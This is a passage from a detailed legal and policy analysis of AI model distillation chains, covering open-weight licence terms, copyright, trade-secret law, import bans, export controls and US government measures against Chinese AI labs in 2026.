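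Cursor was almost certainly above the revenue limit. Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026) put its annual revenue at more than $2 billion, or about $167 million a month. That is a rough figure from a small market-analysis site, but Cursor would still exceed the limit even if the figure were several times too high.

On March 20, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, he said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor the same day. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), it said that Cursor used K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks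 AI, which hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

None of this establishes that Cursor broke the licence. The published condition seems to have required the name on Cursor's interface, but a licensor can agree different terms with a particular company. Moonshot's post shows that it accepted the use of its model, but the public statements don't show what Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor agreed about displaying the name.

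The case suggests that conditions on weights can still matter after extensive further training. Moonshot's condition covers derivative works and has no exception for a model when only a quarter of its training compute went into the original. Cursor said it was complying with the licence and did not argue that its own training had freed it from the terms. But no court tested the condition, and Cursor had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its supplier.

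Cursor built Composer 2 from K2.5's weights, so it is not a precedent for training on outputs. If Cursor had instead trained a separate model on K2.5's answers, the condition would have applied only if the student counted as a derivative work, or if generating the answers counted as using K2.5 "for" the product. On that second, broader reading, Thinking Machines also used K2.5 for a commercial product when it trained Inkling on K2.5's answers. This reading is possible but strained, because a duty to put the name on a product's interface makes most sense for a product that runs the model or a modified copy of it.

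Moonshot's approval also doesn't settle any question about Claude. Moonshot could authorise Cursor to use Moonshot's model, but it could not waive any claim Anthropic had.

Moonshot later tightened its terms. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence and has added a rule for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivative works commercially. The K2.5 condition starts at $20 million a month, twelve times the new limit, and requires the business to display a name rather than negotiate with Moonshot. A large host of K3 would therefore need a direct arrangement like the one Fireworks had for K2.5.

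### The downstream developer's own licence

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0. The licence sets out what Thinking Machines permits, but it can't release users from conditions that others may have the right to impose. If Moonshot's display condition did extend to student models, the maker of a very large product built on Inkling would not learn of it from Inkling's licence.

Licences can also become stricter along a chain. The part of *IndicOCR* that reads text builds on a small Qwen 3.5 model, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0. IndicOCR's own licence adds share-alike terms, a list of forbidden uses, and a rule that very large businesses need a separate licence. The Agaram team then trained on IndicOCR's transcriptions and released the result under Apache 2.0.

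If Anthropic is right that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, the chain starts with Anthropic's terms, but they bind only Alibaba and others who accepted them. A downstream developer has to check the licence for each model whose weights it copied and each source of text it trained on, along with any terms it accepted to obtain the weights or text.

### Share-alike licences for students

A share-alike, or copyleft, licence lets people change and distribute a work if they keep the same licence. Some developers want such licences to cover distilled models. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and a discussion on its forum, *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, examines a draft clause of this kind. The clause counts a new model as a derivative if someone made it through distillation or synthetic data in order to reproduce the original's behaviour.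 Its wording closely resembles the Gemma terms.

The case for the clause is that a licence covering only copied weights is easy to avoid. A company could distill an open model into a closed one, keep much of what made the original valuable, and publish nothing in return. One participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing* argues that a licensor can prevent this without claiming copyright in the outputs. People who download the weights would be bound by their own promise to use the same licence for any student they distill from the model and distribute.

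Another participant compares this to graphics software whose maker sets conditions on every image made with it, which nobody would accept as open source. The reply is that the clause covers only models that depend on the licensed one, not ordinary outputs. That is a real difference, because a student model can replace its teacher in a way that an image cannot replace the program used to make it. The participants still disagree about whether the clause fits the open-source definition, which bars licences from restricting other software distributed alongside the licensed work.

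The clause can't bind people who never accepted the licence. Someone who queries the model through another company's service, or collects outputs that others have posted, may never have seen it. Someone who did accept it could publish a million of the model's answers as a dataset without training a model. They would still be complying with the clause because they haven't distributed a student model, and whoever trains on the dataset never agreed to the clause. Anthropic has the same problem with people who train models on Claude outputs they got from others.

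Proving a violation would also be expensive, as the same discussion acknowledges. The licence's obligations would apply only to a student of the licensed model, and tests of style can confuse that model with related models.

Share-alike terms could also conflict when a student has several teachers. If two teachers' licences each required the student to carry exactly their own terms, its developer could not distribute it without breaking at least one of them. Inkling had several open-weight teachers, so share-alike terms on two of them could have prevented its release. Developers might avoid this by choosing teachers with permissive licences, and share-alike models would then have fewer students.

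Even a fully enforceable clause would not let a closed model's owner control developers at the end of the chain. The downstream developer would make its promise to the intermediary model's maker, which could waive it, as Moonshot could waive its display condition for Cursor.

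## Checking copyright and trade-secret claims

A property right, unlike a contract, can bind people who never agreed to it. If Anthropic had such a right over models trained on Claude's answers, it could sue a downstream developer who had never accepted its terms.

Copyright and trade-secret law are the main possible grounds for a claim against a downstream developer. Copyright law applies even to people who copy in good faith, but trade-secret law applies to a third party only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Under either law, the owner would have to prove its case against the maker of the intermediary model and then separately against the downstream developer.

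### Authorship of a model's answers

US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and named his own AI system as its author. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he built and used the system. The appeals court would not consider this argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office. A closed model's owner would need a very similar argument to claim copyright in the model's outputs, so the decision does not quite rule out such a claim.

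The Copyright Office's January 2025 report makes the argument look weak. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author. The company that trained the model has even less control over a particular answer, because its staff chose the training data and wrote guidelines for the model's behaviour but did not choose the answer's wording.

According to the same report, human-written material keeps its copyright protection if it is still recognisable in a model's output, which usually helps the customer. If a programmer pastes code into Claude and gets back a corrected version, the programmer's copyright still covers whatever remains of the original. Anthropic alleges that proxy operators sell saved conversations like this. A laboratory that trains on them may therefore face a greater risk of copyright claims from the proxy's customers than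 from Anthropic.

Providers have also weakened their own position by assigning outputs to customers. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, an article for software developers, argues that a company can't easily give people outputs and then sue them for having those outputs. Anthropic's assignment is conditional, so the company might keep any rights in answers obtained through false accounts, but the condition can't create a copyright that never existed.

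British law gives more protection to computer-generated works. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it, and protection lasts 50 years. In a 2006 case about an arcade pool game, the High Court treated the game's designer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. By analogy, an AI company might be the author of its model's answers, although a customer who writes a detailed prompt contributes more than someone playing pool. It is also unclear how a work with no human author can meet the usual originality requirement. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule. Even if the rule applied, it would help only against copying in the UK, and the provider would still have to deal with its own assignment of rights to customers.

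Some Chinese courts have recognized copyright in AI-assisted images, but have given it to users. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman was the picture's author, because he had chosen and repeatedly adjusted the prompts and settings. It said the model's designers were not authors. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect an image of a chair because the claimant could not show enough creative input. If a Chinese court applied this reasoning to text, the author of Claude's answers, if there was one, would more likely be the laboratory that wrote the prompts than Anthropic. The laboratory would probably not qualify as an author either if software produced its prompts by the million.

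### What is copied at each hop

Even a valid copyright protects expression, not skill. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes and methods of operation from protection. If Claude explains how to sort a list and writes a program that does it, copyright could at most cover the wording of the explanation and the particular form of the code. A student model that later writes its own program using the same method has copied nothing that copyright protects.

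The intermediary's maker does, however, copy text during training when it saves the teacher's answers and runs them through its training software, often more than once. If the answers were protected by copyright, that copying would need permission or a defence such as fair use.

A downstream developer who downloads the finished model never handles the closed model's answers. The closed model's owner would have to show that the weights contain protected text, or that the intermediary's answers closely resemble the originals. But a developer who downloads and trains on a public dataset of Claude's answers copies them directly, and so is in much the same position as the intermediary's maker.

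Weights can contain text that a model has memorised. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which the models could reproduce almost exactly. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court had held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the facts differed. Together they suggest that copyright in a memorised passage could apply to every copy of the weights. A student model trained only a few times on each of a million different answers is less likely to memorise long passages from them than to memorise famous lyrics that appear all over the web.

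No US court appears to have settled whether copyright protects the weights themselves. The argument for protection is that the Copyright Act defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used directly or indirectly in a computer to produce a result, and that developers make many choices when they design and train a model. The argument against it is that an optimisation procedure, not a person, sets the value of each weight. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected the structure and parameters of a ByteDance image-effects model, but under unfair-competition law instead of copyright.

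Whether weights can be copyrighted makes little difference to the closed model's owner, because training Kimi on Claude's text doesn't copy Claude's weights. Copyright in weights would mainly give Moonshot more control over people who copy Kimi.

### Fair use after *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Fair use is a US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in an AI training case, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

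Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine for court opinions that would compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence. Ross got the material indirectly, through a contractor called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. LegalEase's drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Ross then trained its search engine on the memos.

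In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly. The trial judge had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court opinions. He found that no reasonable juror could doubt that the drafters had copied 2,243 of the headnotes, or 79 percent.

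If a closed model's owner had a copyright to enforce, the Ross ruling would help it against an intermediary's maker such as Moonshot, whose Kimi competes with Claude and does much the same work. But people wrote Westlaw's headnotes, so the court did not have to consider whether machine-written text is protected at all. Also, unlike Kimi, Ross's search engine wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing opinions.

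Courts have ruled more favorably on generative models. In 2025, two trial judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training such models on books was highly transformative and was fair use. The *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Moonshot could make the same arguments as Anthropic and Meta, but it would have more trouble defending how it allegedly obtained the text, because the *Bartz* judge treated Anthropic's library of pirated books separately and did not excuse it. Anthropic settled that case for $1.5 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

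Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court in the Philadelphia ruling misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger would matter a great deal for model outputs if copyright ever protected them, because many of the most useful training examples are short proofs, calculations and standard pieces of code, which leave little choice of expression.

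LegalEase did the copying, but it made the memos for Ross, and on appeal Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase had done. Ross is therefore more like a company that pays a vendor to collect Claude's answers than a downstream developer who downloads K2.5 from a public website. The memos also followed the headnotes closely, while K2.5 composes new answers. The trial judge did reject Ross's defence of innocent infringement, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes, so good faith would do little to help a downstream developer who had copied protected text.

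### What could count as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks a closed model's weights and training methods easily meet this test, but that it is harder to show that the outputs do. A distiller gets the outputs and not the weights, so a claim depends largely on what exactly the owner says the secret is.

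| Possible secret | Is it secret? | Measures to protect it | What a distiller obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer shown to a customer | No, as the customer may publish it | Terms restrict its use in training, but not its disclosure | The answer itself |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Probably, unless the provider has released them | The service returns only summaries | The traces, if it manages to recover them |
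| The weights | Yes | Only the provider and trusted hosts hold them | Nothing directly |
| The model's learned behaviour as a whole | Disputed | Customers can query the model but not download it | An approximation |

An individual answer is also a poor candidate for a trade secret because only the secret's owner can sue under the Act, and providers have assigned the answers to their customers. The provider would therefore have to claim something larger, such as the behaviour that a very large collection of answers reveals. Legal Layer defends this broader claim and treats the outputs as the means of extracting the secret. It accepts that no court protects a general ability to do something well, so the owner would have the difficult task of distinguishing Claude's protected behaviour from ordinary competence at programming.

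Providers have a stronger trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning traces because they deliberately withhold them. In court, Anthropic could cite its finding that student models learn more from full traces than from summaries as evidence that the secrecy is valuable. Traces that closed services used to return to customers would not qualify as trade secrets.

It is still hard to treat a trace as a trade secret because, unlike the formula for a drink, it doesn't exist until someone asks the model a question. A court might accept each trace as information that Anthropic generates and keeps to itself. Or it might treat the trace as another sample of the model's behaviour, in which case the provider would again have to show that the behaviour as a whole is secret.

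### Improper means and reverse engineering

Under the Act, improper means of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage through electronic or other means. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering, which the Supreme Court described in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) as starting with a known product and working backward to discover how it was made. A distiller would say that it did this when it paid for access, studied the answers and built its own product.

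Legal Layer replies that the reverse-engineering defence protects people who hold a product free of restrictions, and that customers who knowingly break a ban on distillation lose it. It cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* and *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which federal appeals courts enforced licence terms that restricted uses copyright law would have allowed. But both courts enforced the terms as contracts, and neither held that breaking such a term is trade-secret theft.

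In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), a case about software for decrypting DVDs, one justice of California's Supreme Court took the opposite view, doubting that a company could use a standard consumer contract to change the legal meaning of improper means. He wrote separately, so his opinion doesn't bind other courts. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for Rutgers University's institute for information policy and law (RIIPL), points out that some courts have held that knowingly breaking terms of use to get information is improper. Tishler considers the question open.

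Terms that ban training competing models generally leave customers free to show the answers to anyone, so the bans are hard to describe as a duty to maintain secrecy. Using a false identity fits the statute better, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. If Anthropic can prove that Moonshot or Alibaba staff used thousands of fraudulent accounts, it would not have to rely on the terms alone.

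The nearest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could ask for a quote, but together the quotes reproduced much of Compulife's database. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the database could still be a trade secret and that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more than any person could. According to Legal Layer, the defendants lost when the case went back to the trial court, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2024.

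The Compulife bot worked at a scale similar to Alibaba's alleged distillation. It averaged almost 11 million quotes a day, several times the peak rate Anthropic reports for Alibaba, although Alibaba's alleged total is larger. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend the Compulife reasoning to distillation. Legal Layer is more cautious because Compulife's rivals rebuilt a database record by record, while a distiller estimates how a model behaves.

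The Atlanta court assumed that Compulife had invited people to ask for quotes by hand. But Anthropic sells access for use by software and charges by the token, so a large volume of automated requests is normal. A court would probably need more than volume, such as false accounts or attempts to recover hidden traces.

European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess without a valid duty to limit what they learn. Legal Layer says a contract can remove this permission, and the directive's preamble supports that. But the operative text can also be read to mean that such a duty matters only for products that are not publicly available. It is untested whether an online service open to almost any paying customer counts as publicly available.

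The owner's best trade-secret claim against the intermediary's maker would be that it used false identities to obtain hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba come closest to this, since they include collecting the reasoning of two named Claude models through fraudulent accounts. The Act makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by improper means, even without using it. Anthropic might prefer a claim based on acquisition alone, because its published evidence of collection is stronger than its evidence of training.

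To obtain substantial damages or stop the release of a model, a plaintiff would probably also have to prove use. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains why that is difficult when even a model's developers can't say how a particular input led to a particular ability. Training records would be better evidence than the model, but the plaintiff needs a plausible enough case before a court will order the defendant to hand them over. Getting them from a company in China could be even harder.

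### What a downstream developer must have known

A downstream developer who did not use improper means can still be liable under the Act for using a trade secret if, at the time of use, the developer knew or had reason to know that the secret came through someone who did. Because knowledge is judged at the time of use, a developer who downloaded a model innocently could become liable by continuing to use the secret after a convincing letter from its owner gives the developer reason to know.

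Public accusations are a weaker form of notice. When Anthropic accused Moonshot in February, it named neither K2.5 nor a particular secret. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of taking American models' capabilities (The New Indian Express, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

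A developer who starts from Qwen 3.7 today has had more specific notice than Thinking Machines had about K2.5, because Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba names that version. The developer could still reasonably say it had no way to check Anthropic's unpublished records. Legal Layer warns that "we just downloaded the weights" is no defence, but in the same article it calls proof of knowledge an "incredibly high bar" when someone trains on a public dataset.

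Knowledge matters only if the information is still secret. Information generally stops being a trade secret once it is freely available, even if the person who published it had stolen it. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a federal court in Virginia held that someone who merely downloads information from the internet does not misappropriate it. A California appeals court reached a similar conclusion in the DVD case in 2004, because so many websites had already posted the decryption program. Brief or obscure publication might not destroy a secret, but Moonshot published K2.5 on the main site for open models and left it there.

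The closed model's owner can correctly answer that Moonshot published Kimi's weights and not Claude's, so Claude's secrets are intact. But if Kimi's weights don't disclose Claude's secret, it is unclear what the downstream developer has taken, and if they do, the information is no longer secret.

The owner could respond that the secret is in Kimi's weights but nobody can read it there, so releasing the weights did not disclose it. *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010) is a serious obstacle to this argument in California. Intel had bought software from a company that built it with Silvaco's stolen source code. The state appeals court held that Intel had not used the secret, because it could run the program but had never seen the source code. The court reasoned that someone who eats a pie does not thereby use its recipe.

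A developer who only runs K2.5 is in a position very similar to Intel's. A developer who trains a new model on K2.5's answers does more than use a finished product, because they are trying to make another one. They still learn nothing about how Anthropic trained Claude, though, and Moonshot allows anyone to generate those answers. The owner's claim is perhaps strongest against someone who buys hidden Claude traces from a vendor and knows how the vendor got them, because this buyer privately receives the alleged secret itself.

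### Import bans and infringing goods

An owner that can't easily sue each user might try to stop the product at the border. Section 337 of the US Tariff Act lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, exclude imports that infringe copyright or result from unfair competition, including the theft of trade secrets. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld an import ban on railway wheels that a Chinese company had made with an American firm's secrets, even though the theft took place in China. For a trade-secret claim, the owner must also show that the imports injure or threaten to injure an American industry.

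The Commission probably has no power over downloaded weights. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company making dental aligners in Texas had received digital models of patients' teeth over the internet from Pakistan. The same appeals court held that the files were not "articles" because the law covers only material things. The Commission could more plausibly exclude a phone or a robot that arrives with a Chinese model installed. That would affect importers who had never dealt with Anthropic, but not an American start-up that downloads the same model or Thinking Machines, which trained Inkling itself.

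A limited exclusion order covers the goods of companies named in the case, while a general exclusion order covers infringing goods from any source, including companies not named. The Commission needs special reasons to issue a general order, for example that a limited one would be easy to evade.

The EU rule could reach further along the chain. The Trade Secrets Directive defines infringing goods as goods whose design, functioning, production or marketing benefits significantly from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A person who makes, sells or imports such goods acts unlawfully if they knew, or ought to have known, of the unlawful use. The goods don't have to contain or reveal the secret, so its owner would avoid the difficulty with *Silvaco*.

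The owner would still need a valid secret at the start and would have to show that the benefit was significant, which outsiders can't measure for Kimi or Inkling. It is also unsettled whether a free download counts as "goods". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that software supplied by download could be goods under a different directive, on commercial agents, but that case concerned software sold for a fee.

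The directive also gives some protection to people who acted in good faith. If someone did not originally know about the wrongdoing, a court can order them to pay compensation instead of banning them from using the secret, provided a ban would cause disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. A defendant can also ask the court to lift a ban if the secret becomes public through no fault of their own. If Moonshot had published the secret, a downstream developer could use this last provision, but Moonshot could not.

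Legal Layer also raises the EU's database right, which prohibits taking large parts of certain databases without permission. This right is unlikely to help American providers, because it belongs to makers based in the EU and protects investment in collecting existing material, whereas a language model creates its answers.

### Lawsuits up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment on these questions in a suit against a distiller or a developer who built on a distilled model. In May, Tishler found no decision that directly addressed them. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three laboratories when it made its first accusations in February.

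The closest American case is *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused Pathway, a Canadian competitor, of using specially written prompts to extract trade secrets from the chatbot. Hrdy lists its other claims as breach of contract, unauthorised access to a computer, and bypassing controls on access to copyrighted material. The last claim requires that the controls protect a copyrighted work, so it would fit instructions written by the company's staff better than answers generated by the model. Pathway was accused of querying the service directly, so a judgment against it would do little to establish whether someone who only downloaded a model that Pathway had published would be liable.

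Recent suits between AI companies mostly concern employees. On June 15, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI without letting xAI amend its complaint again. xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Apple filed a separate suit against OpenAI on July 10, which Legal Layer describes as a dispute about hardware designs. Neither case involves distillation, but the dismissal shows how much a court may require a plaintiff to allege before it considers the evidence. A closed model's owner who sued a downstream developer would have to allege facts showing what that developer knew, as well as what the intermediary model's maker had done.

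## Checking national rules when the intermediary is foreign

A government can restrict a foreign model without proving that anyone owns Claude's answers, so national rules could apply to developers whom Anthropic has little chance of suing. A rule's effect depends on whether it applies to the foreign company that made the model, the host that stores the weights, the domestic user, or a user in a third country. Up to early December 2026, most US measures concerned the Chinese makers or advised American ones. No federal law appears to stop a private American developer from downloading Kimi or Qwen and building on it.

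### US measures in 2026

| Date | Measure | Legal force | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | White House memo on distillation | None outside government | Federal officials |
| June | Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding until lifted on June 30 | Anthropic and its users |
| September 8 | Advisory naming six Chinese companies | None | American AI companies |
| October 1 | China FIREWALL Act | Bill only | Federal agencies and their software suppliers |
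| October | Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bill only | The Defense Department and its suppliers |
| November 23 | Entity List entry for an Alibaba subsidiary | Binding | Anyone who sends it American items |

In the April memo, Michael Kratsios committed the White House to sharing information with AI companies about distillation attempts and helping them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. He promised only to explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that President Trump was then preparing for a trip to Beijing, where he hoped to win economic concessions.

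The June controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were binding, but distillation was not the stated reason for them. The Commerce Department imposed them because of the models' hacking abilities, according to *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank. The government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On June 30, Anthropic announced the end of the controls, but a week later only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. The controls could have interrupted the first hop of a distillation chain, from Claude to a Chinese model, but they did not restrict anyone who already had Kimi's weights.

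In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. He did not publish the test results, and no sanctions had followed by the September advisory.

### The September advisory

In the fullest official accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a stronger claim than the published research on distillation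 supports.

The advisory has no legal force. Its three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. None of these concerns people who download the six companies' models, but if a distiller trains a model on altered answers and publishes it, any errors may reach developers who download it and never queried the American model.

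The agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This makes Kratsios's July accusation formal, but the agencies don't give the number of exchanges or the dates. They also allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. K2 helped to teach K2.5, so if the agencies are right, Inkling's line of teachers goes back to OpenAI, whether or not it also includes Claude.

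At least one part of the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list existed. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under Apache 2.0, so nobody needed a false account to distill it. These problems don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason to grade the evidence for each claimed hop separately, even when a government makes the claim.

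### Whether the accused companies are on the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods, software or technology. Officials may add a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against US security or foreign-policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that Anthropic's evidence of fraudulent accounts easily meets this fairly low standard.

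Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had still not blacklisted anyone over distillation by mid-October.

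On November 23 Commerce listed a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the six companies, but for another reason. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department saw a significant risk that the subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and six other companies in South-East Asia would help divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would contest the decision. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had taken place.

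The entry covers Apex but not its parent, Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The Affiliates Rule, which the government suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce, extends a listing to companies at least half owned by a listed company. It would not extend the Apex entry to Alibaba, because it does not cover a listed company's owner.

Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 because, according to the government, its AI research helped modernise China's military. No listing for distillation itself appears to have followed by early December.

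### What a listing forbids

Zhipu's case is good evidence that a listing does little to stop people from using published weights. Eighteen months after Commerce listed the company, its GLM-5.2 model was attracting great interest in Silicon Valley, as The Straits Times reports.

An Entity List entry restricts what people may send to the listed company, not what they may receive from it. If Commerce listed Moonshot, an American start-up could still download K2.5 from a public site, run it, fine-tune it and sell the result, because none of these steps sends anything to Moonshot. The start-up would need a licence to supply Moonshot with chips, unpublished software or private technical help. Commerce reviews licence applications for Apex under a presumption of denial, and would probably do the same for Moonshot.

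The restriction applies to American items even outside the United States. A dealer in Brazil would need a licence to resell American chips to Moonshot, but a Brazilian developer who only downloaded K2.5 would not need one. Many banks and cloud companies avoid listed firms even where the law allows them to do business together, so listing Moonshot could still make it harder to find a host for Kimi.

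### Published information and open weights

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which generally don't apply to published information and software. Software counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website. Exceptions include some encryption software.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule did not cover published weights, however powerful the model. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

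Because of the exclusion, the same file can require an export licence when shared privately but not when published. Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes Qwen. If it posts the new weights on Hugging Face, it needs no licence, even though Zhipu can download them. If it keeps the weights private and sends a copy only to Zhipu, it needs a licence because Zhipu is on the list and the software is unpublished.

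Kimi K2.5 fits the definition of published software well, because Moonshot's licence allows anyone to pass on copies. K3's status is slightly less certain because its licence has a rule for large hosts, but that rule limits commercial use more than redistribution, so K3 probably counts as published too.

Commerce could rewrite the exclusion to require a licence for published weights, but that requirement would fall mainly on American developers who want to publish their own models, and it could not bring back copies already abroad.

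### Sanctions that would reach users

Blocking sanctions would affect downstream developers more than an Entity List entry would. An essay in Just Security proposes starting with Entity List entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If the laboratories continued distilling, the president would declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and could stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. Officials could also sanction individual researchers and the operators of proxy services. As a last step, the government would block the laboratories' property and forbid Americans to deal with them. According to the essay, the first step would cause little trouble for businesses that have built Chinese models into their work, but the later steps would disrupt them.

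For example, if Moonshot were under blocking sanctions, a large American host that needs a separate agreement with it under K3's licence could not lawfully sign or pay for one. The host would have to stop offering K3 or breach the licence. A host of R1 would be in a better position because its MIT licence requires no dealings with DeepSeek.

A free download might remain legal even under sanctions. IEEPA does not allow the president to ban imports of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this exception to block restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has tested whether the exception covers model weights. A company could argue that a published file of numbers is information, and the government could answer that the file is a working product.

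### Purchasing bans and derivative models

Governments have more freedom to choose their own software. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state devices, and Australia's federal government banned the company's products from its own systems. The US defence act of December 2025 requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek from its systems. Such rules bind officials and sometimes contractors, but not private users.

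Two proposals would extend the purchasing bans to American products built on Chinese models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on October 1. According to Zhou, their bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or acquiring software that relies on such models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A company that built its product on Kimi could lose its federal customers even if it had broken no contract and infringed no property right.

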